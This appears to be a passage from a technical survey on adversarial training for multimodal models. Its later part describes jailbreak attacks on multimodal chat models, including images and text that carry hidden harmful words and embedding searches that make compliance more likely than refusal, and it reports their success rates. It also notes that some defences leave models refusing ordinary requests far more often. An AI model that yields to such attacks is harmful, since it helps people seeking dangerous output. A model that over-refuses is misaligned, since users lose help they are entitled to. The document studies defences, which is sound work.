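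Gan and colleagues estimate that VILLA, with the usual three attack steps, takes three times as much computation as ordinary training. They used it for half of the smaller model's 200,000 pre-training updates, which by that estimate doubles the total computation for pre-training.

**Perturbing all the features jointly.** Changing one modality at a time can make it inconsistent with the others. *Learning Multimodal Data Augmentation in Feature Space* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to judge whether a photograph supports a sentence. The photograph shows a plane with a loop of smoke, and the sentence is about the loop. If a standard image augmentation crops out the loop, the label "supported" becomes wrong.

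Their method, LeMDA, learns to change the features of all modalities together. Let $z$ stand for the feature vectors just before the model combines them, and let $g$ be the head above that point. A second network, $G$, takes all the vectors in $z$ and produces altered ones. The head then gives two outputs,

$$\hat y = g(z), \qquad \hat y_G = g(G(z)).$$

The main model trains to lower the loss on both, $L(\hat y) + L(\hat y_G)$. At the same time, $G$ trains to lower

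$$-L(\hat y_G) + L_{\text{consist}}(\hat y, \hat y_G).$$

The adversarial loss, $-L(\hat y_G)$, rewards $G$ for producing features that the model gets wrong. The consistency loss penalises $G$ if the two outputs differ too much, measured for example by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because $G$ is a variational autoencoder, its training also includes a term that regularises its internal code. LeMDA needs no gradient search for each example, because $G$ produces a perturbation in one pass. Instead of setting a perturbation radius, it relies on the consistency loss to keep the changes moderate.

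Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. One change to the features gives 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and another gives 0.4, 0.05 and 0.55. The adversarial loss is the same for both changes because the correct class has a probability of 0.4 each time. But the divergence from the clean output is 0.11 for the first change, which keeps the model's answer, and 0.61 for the second, which makes the model choose the third class. The consistency loss is therefore lower for the first change.

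Liu and colleagues illustrate this idea with two classes, but it doesn't work there because the probability of the correct class determines the whole output. Two changes with the same adversarial loss therefore also have the same consistency loss.

The weight of the consistency loss matters too. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class for the clean features, $q$ its probability for the altered ones and $\beta$ the weight. If the consistency loss is the divergence of $q$ from $p$, then $G$ tries to maximise

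$$-\log q - \beta\left(p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right).$$

For $\beta > 1/p$, the maximum is at $q = (\beta p - 1)/(\beta - 1)$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 2$, $G$ would lower the probability only to 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the expression keeps rising as $q$ approaches zero, so the consistency loss slows $G$ but does not stop it from lowering the probability. The published update rule shows no weight on the consistency loss, although Liu and colleagues describe the strength of that term as a design choice.

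**Results on ordinary data.** LeMDA was tested on eight datasets. Most of the scores below are accuracies. The Petfinder score is a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, and the Kickstarter score measures how well the model ranks projects. Manifold Mixup blends the hidden features of two training examples and doesn't use an adversary.

| Dataset | Modalities | No augmentation | Manifold Mixup | Adversarial loss only | LeMDA |
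|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | image, text | 0.6939 | 0.6878 | 0.7433 | 0.7562 |
| Food101 | image, text | 0.9387 | 0.9390 | 0.9433 | 0.9452 |
| SNLI-VE | image, text | 0.7916 | 0.7929 | not reported | 0.7981 |
| Petfinder | image, text, table | 0.2911 | 0.3492 | 0.3369 | 0.3537 |
| Melbourne Airbnb | text, table | 0.3946 | 0.3840 | 0.3935 | 0.4047 |
| News Channel | text, table | 0.4754 | 0.4757 | 0.4851 | 0.4798 |
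| Wine Reviews | text, table | 0.8192 | 0.8126 | 0.8228 | 0.8262 |
| Kickstarter | text, table | 0.7571 | 0.7578 | 0.7609 | 0.7614 |

LeMDA improved all eight scores, but only the gains on Hateful Memes and Petfinder were much larger than one percentage point. On Petfinder, Manifold Mixup achieved 93% of LeMDA's gain without searching for harmful perturbations. On Hateful Memes, a method that blends images and joins texts came close to LeMDA, with a score of 0.7510.

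The adversarial loss alone helped on six of the seven datasets in this comparison, though usually less than the full method. On the seventh, Airbnb, it scored 0.3935, slightly below training without augmentation, and adding the consistency loss raised the score to 0.4047.

The smallest gains are uncertain. On News Channel, LeMDA's improvement from 0.4754 to 0.4798 amounts to about 22 of the 5,071 test articles. LeMDA scored 0.4869 on the same dataset in the comparison of loss terms, so its two scores differ by more than the gain. This difference also explains why the adversarial loss alone appears to beat LeMDA on that dataset.

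LeMDA is easiest to use when each modality has its own encoder and the model combines a few vectors near the end. If the model mixes modalities early, $G$ has to change a vector for every image patch and word piece. Liu and colleagues say this usually takes too much computation, though they did it for SNLI-VE with half the usual batch size.

Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) retested LeMDA on 22 datasets in *Bag of Tricks for Multimodal AutoML with Image, Text, and Tabular Data*, starting from a better-trained model. Tang also helped develop LeMDA. They compared it with Manifold Mixup and with input augmentation, which distorted images and edited texts but left tabular data unchanged. The table gives average scores.

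| Augmentation | Text + table | Image + text | Image + table | All three | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.701 | 0.830 | 0.590 | 0.672 |
| On the inputs | 0.601 | 0.710 | 0.832 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| Manifold Mixup | 0.601 | 0.706 | 0.805 | 0.550 | 0.657 |
| LeMDA | 0.604 | 0.705 | 0.826 | 0.586 | 0.672 |

LeMDA's overall average was the same as without augmentation. It did best on text with tables, where standard augmentations are least useful, but its lead was only 0.004. Manifold Mixup can also be applied to any modality, but it lowered the average by 0.040 on datasets that combine images, text and tables.

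The Petfinder gain disappeared, and the score fell from 0.399 without augmentation to 0.389 with LeMDA. News Channel fell from 0.511 to 0.507, while Airbnb rose from 0.417 to 0.424. Before testing augmentation, Tang and colleagues had raised the Petfinder score from 0.353 to 0.399 with ordinary improvements to training, such as limiting the size of gradients and increasing the learning rate gradually at the start. LeMDA's original gain may therefore have come partly from making up for weaker training.

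### One setting for every modality

LeMDA uses the same confidence threshold for all its datasets. It applies the consistency loss only when the model gives some class a probability above 0.5, because low-confidence predictions are unreliable. The threshold applies to the model's output, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the features. Methods that use a perturbation radius have to account for that scale directly.

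Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, set the radius for each modality in proportion to the size of its features. If $x_m$ holds the features of modality $m$, the radius is

$$\epsilon_m = \lambda \|x_m\|_F,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Euclidean length of all the numbers taken together. With $\lambda = 0.1$, video features of length 40 may move by 4 and text features of length 10 by 1. This makes $\lambda$ independent of scale, as with the normalised radii described earlier.

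However, equal percentages did not have equal effects. When Zhang and colleagues attacked one modality at a time with the same $\lambda$, some proved much more vulnerable than others. A first-order approximation shows why. If modality $m$ receives a share $w_m$ of the total perturbation, the best single step raises the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \,\|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F\, \|x_m\|_F.$$

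They therefore estimate a modality's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its gradient by the size of its features. Suppose the products are 0.8 for video, 0.3 for text and 0.1 for audio. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss rises by about 0.040 if the shares are equal and 0.062 if they are proportional to vulnerability (67%, 25% and 8%). Zhang and colleagues use this idea for a stronger test attack, adding a step that adjusts how uneven the shares are.

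The estimate is also independent of scale, because rescaling the features changes the gradients by the inverse factor.

**The training penalty.** Their defence, VARMAT, doesn't divide the perturbation this way during training. It adds a penalty on the gradients to an ordinary single-step method:

$$\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|_F.$$

Zhang and colleagues leave the size of the features out of the penalty because they fear the model would otherwise shrink its features towards zero. But without that factor, the penalty depends on scale again, so a model can lower it just by enlarging its features.

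The weight $\beta$ also has to suit the size of the gradients in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm and relative radius on three datasets, but set $\beta$ to 1,000 for CMU-MOSEI and to 50 for UR-FUNNY and AVMNIST. CMU-MOSEI contains video, text and audio for judging sentiment, UR-FUNNY contains the same three modalities for detecting humour, and AVMNIST pairs images with audio.

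The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD on the features at $\lambda = 0.5$, without and with VARMAT. With three modalities that share the perturbation equally, this value of $\lambda$ lets each modality's feature vector move by a sixth of its length. An example counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly before and after the attack. The four base methods all use single-step attacks. FGSM-RS starts from a random point, and the other three use information from earlier epochs.

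| Base method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.00% | 5.20% | 0.12% |
| FGSM-RS | 55.76% → 68.49% | 40.45% → 56.43% | 1.78% → 3.08% |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77% → 68.58% | 49.43% → 57.18% | 0.35% → 11.08% |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79% → 67.46% | 46.50% → 54.25% | 1.22% → 4.50% |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73% → 65.58% | 41.21% → 59.55% | 1.17% → 5.70% |

VARMAT improved every result but left AVMNIST close to unprotected. The best result on AVMNIST, 11.08%, came with a drop in clean accuracy from 67.72% to 62.16%. On CMU-MOSEI, clean accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra training time as negligible. This is surprising because a gradient penalty usually requires differentiating the gradient, and a similar penalty tripled the training time of FGSM in Park and Lee's experiments.

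The PGD attack was fairly weak. Each of its ten steps covered a tenth of the radius, so it could reach the edge of the permitted region only by moving in a straight line. This may be why it lowered accuracy only slightly more than FGSM did. For the CMU-MOSEI model trained with FGSM-RS and VARMAT, accuracy was 69.80% under FGSM and 68.49% under PGD. The attack that concentrates on vulnerable modalities lowered it further, to 64.91%.

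Training directly on that stronger attack lowered accuracy on CMU-MOSEI to between 17.51% and 52.14%, below all four base methods. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because changing the shares from epoch to epoch conflicts with methods that reuse earlier information. That doesn't explain why accuracy with FGSM-RS fell from 55.76% to 35.54%, since by their description FGSM-RS reuses no earlier information.

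All the main tests attacked features, and Zhang and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by its accuracy under a feature attack. A smaller experiment shows that a model can score well on such tests and still be vulnerable to attacks on its inputs. For this experiment, they trained models on CMU-MOSEI with a penalty on the full product of feature size and gradient size, and compared them with VARMAT. They then applied the relative radius to the inputs instead of the features, with $\lambda = 0.1$.

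| Base method | Product penalty: feature attack | Product penalty: input attack | VARMAT: feature attack | VARMAT: input attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 75.83% | 7.15% | 68.49% | 9.58% |
| FGSM-EP | 74.52% | 29.51% | 68.58% | 50.03% |
| FGSM-MEP | 74.31% | 13.74% | 67.46% | 39.33% |
| FGSM-PCO | 72.80% | 2.76% | 65.58% | 53.67% |

The product penalty, which penalises feature size as well as gradients, gave the best accuracy under feature attacks with every base method and the worst under input attacks. With FGSM-RS, its accuracy was 75.83% under the feature attack and 7.15% under the input attack. VARMAT's accuracy under the same input attack was only 9.58%. With the other three base methods, accuracy under the input attack was between 39.33% and 53.67% for VARMAT and between 2.76% and 29.51% for the product penalty.

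Accuracy under the feature attack didn't show which version of VARMAT was best. The version based on FGSM-PCO had the lowest accuracy under the feature attack but the highest under the input attack. The version based on FGSM-RS came within 0.1 percentage points of the top score under the feature attack but did by far the worst under the input attack.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the product penalty's failure to shrinking features. But shrinking the features doesn't lower the penalty if the next layer compensates, because the product stays the same. The covering condition suggests another explanation, that the encoder magnifies changes in the input, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

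The input attack is a limited test because it can create inputs outside the valid range and its strength isn't comparable with the feature attack's. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how the base methods perform against the input attack without VARMAT, so the experiment doesn't show whether VARMAT protects inputs better than ordinary single-step training on features.

Using one radius for raw inputs also affects modalities unequally. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked UniBind, a model that maps six modalities into one feature space: images, video, audio, thermal images, 3D point clouds and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. At a radius of 2/255, accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero on point clouds, but only from 34.7% to 17.0% on one video dataset.

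Liao and colleagues freeze the encoders and train a separate small network for each modality on the encoder's output for altered inputs, a method they call calibration. The attack changes the data before they reach the encoder, so this is input-space training even though they train only the last part of the model. They compared several training losses, including cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and InfoNCE, which pulls together the features of examples from the same class. Each cell shows accuracy on clean data and then under AutoAttack at 8/255.

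| Modality | Original UniBind | Cross-entropy | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | 82.9% / 0.3% | 63.8% / 4.7% | 82.8% / 5.3% |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | 34.7% / 13.7% | 62.9% / 61.5% | 43.8% / 34.0% |
| Event camera | 12.7% / 2.7% | 14.1% / 10.8% | 15.5% / 10.1% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% / 0.0% | 31.0% / 61.5% | 49.6% / 34.8% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% / 0.2% | 74.5% / 98.6% | 83.5% / 17.6% |
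| Audio | 70.6% / 1.5% | 40.1% / 48.3% | 63.5% / 15.1% |

The best loss depends on the modality and the aim. For audio, cross-entropy gives higher accuracy under attack, while InfoNCE gives higher clean accuracy. For ImageNet, InfoNCE is higher on both measures, although neither loss gives much protection.

Some of these numbers can't measure robustness to an attacker who knows the finished model. With cross-entropy, accuracy on thermal images rises from 74.5% without an attack to 98.6% with one, and it also rises on point clouds and audio. An attack on the finished model would leave inputs it already misclassifies unchanged, so accuracy couldn't rise. Liao and colleagues generated the training attacks in advance and probably computed the test attacks on the original model too.

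The thermal images have only two classes, "person" and "background", so an attack that always pushes an image towards the wrong class reveals the correct one. The added network can learn to predict the class opposite to the one the attack pushes towards. Wu and colleagues' image adapter apparently detected similar traces of the correct label.

### Does robustness carry from one modality to another?

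A shared feature space doesn't by itself make every modality robust, as UniBind's original scores show. Liao and colleagues also train each added network on only one modality, so their method isn't designed to transfer protection from one modality to another.

It is more plausible that protection carries over from one modality to another if a single part of the model makes the decision for all of them and training changes that part. In multimodal chat models, a vision encoder turns an image into vectors, an adapter converts these into the format of word embeddings, and a language model processes them along with the text. The language model is the shared part, and it determines whether a request is refused, whether the attack is in the image or the text.

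Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested this directly. They trained only the language model with CAT, which perturbs word embeddings, or with R2D2, which trains on altered text. They then reconnected it to the vision encoder and attacked the combined model. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six models and includes their own method, SafeMLLM.

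| Attack | What it changes | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | image | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | image | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG | text | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | text | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | image and text | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | image and text | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

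CAT trained on no images, yet it cut the success of the two image attacks by 69% and 87%, compared with 84% and 68% for the two text attacks. On average, the protection carried over to images almost fully. It was weaker against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which hide harmful words inside a picture.

The models behind these averages differed widely. After CAT, ImgJP succeeded on 4% of requests against the larger LLaVA model, but on 50% against the larger MiniGPT-v4, down from 65%. FigStep's success rate against the smaller MiniGPT-v4 rose from 22% to 28%. Some of the carry-over may also come from models refusing more often in general, which makes them resist attacks through any modality. Fu and Wang found that CAT can make a chat model much less useful.

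**Embeddings that stand in for images.** SafeMLLM places a block of adjustable embeddings, $P^h$, before the request and another, $P^t$, after it. The first block stands in for an altered image, because these models read the image before the text, and the second stands in for an added string of text. Let $x$ be the harmful request, $c$ an answer that begins to comply and $r$ a refusal. With $p(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives an answer after reading $P^h$, $x$ and $P^t$, the search lowers

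$$-\log p(c) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(c) - \log p(r)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\lambda$ is now the weight of the second term. The first term makes compliance more likely, and the second makes it more likely than refusal. Training then keeps the two blocks fixed and swaps $c$ and $r$ in the formula, so that the model learns to refuse. An additional loss on harmless questions about images preserves its usefulness.

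Like CAT, SafeMLLM avoids a search through words, and its gradient steps also skip the vision encoder. Its blocks are less restricted than CAT's perturbations because they add new positions and the update rule does not limit how far their vectors can move. This makes them more like an altered image, which reaches the language model as additional vectors before the text.

Yin and colleagues removed one block at a time and repeated the ImgJP attack on the three larger models to find out how much each block contributes.

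| Training | MiniGPT-v4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Only the block after the request | 5% | 23% | 1% |
| Only the block before the request | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Both blocks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training greatly reduced the success of image attacks even without the stand-in for the image. The stand-in mattered most for InstructBLIP, where 23% of the attacks succeeded without it. So protection carries over from the text position to the image position, but training with embeddings in the image position protects more reliably.

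SafeMLLM differs from CAT in more than the position of the perturbations. It also trains the adapter between the vision encoder and the language model, uses harmless image questions during training, and has a different loss. When SafeMLLM was trained without the loss terms that compare compliance with refusal, ImgJP succeeded 23% of the time against MiniGPT-v4 and 18% against InstructBLIP.

The loss on harmless questions was needed to keep MiniGPT-v4 and InstructBLIP useful. Without it, a judge model's rating of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 6.81 to 2.10 for MiniGPT-v4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 for InstructBLIP. Yin and colleagues attribute these drops to frequent refusals. LLaVA's rating fell only from 7.45 to 7.29.

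Yin and colleagues tested only images and text, and they warn that the method may not work against attacks through audio or video. Tables would be even harder, because a realistic attack has to satisfy the rules that connect their columns. Zhang and colleagues mention medical tables as a reason to perturb features, but they did not test any.
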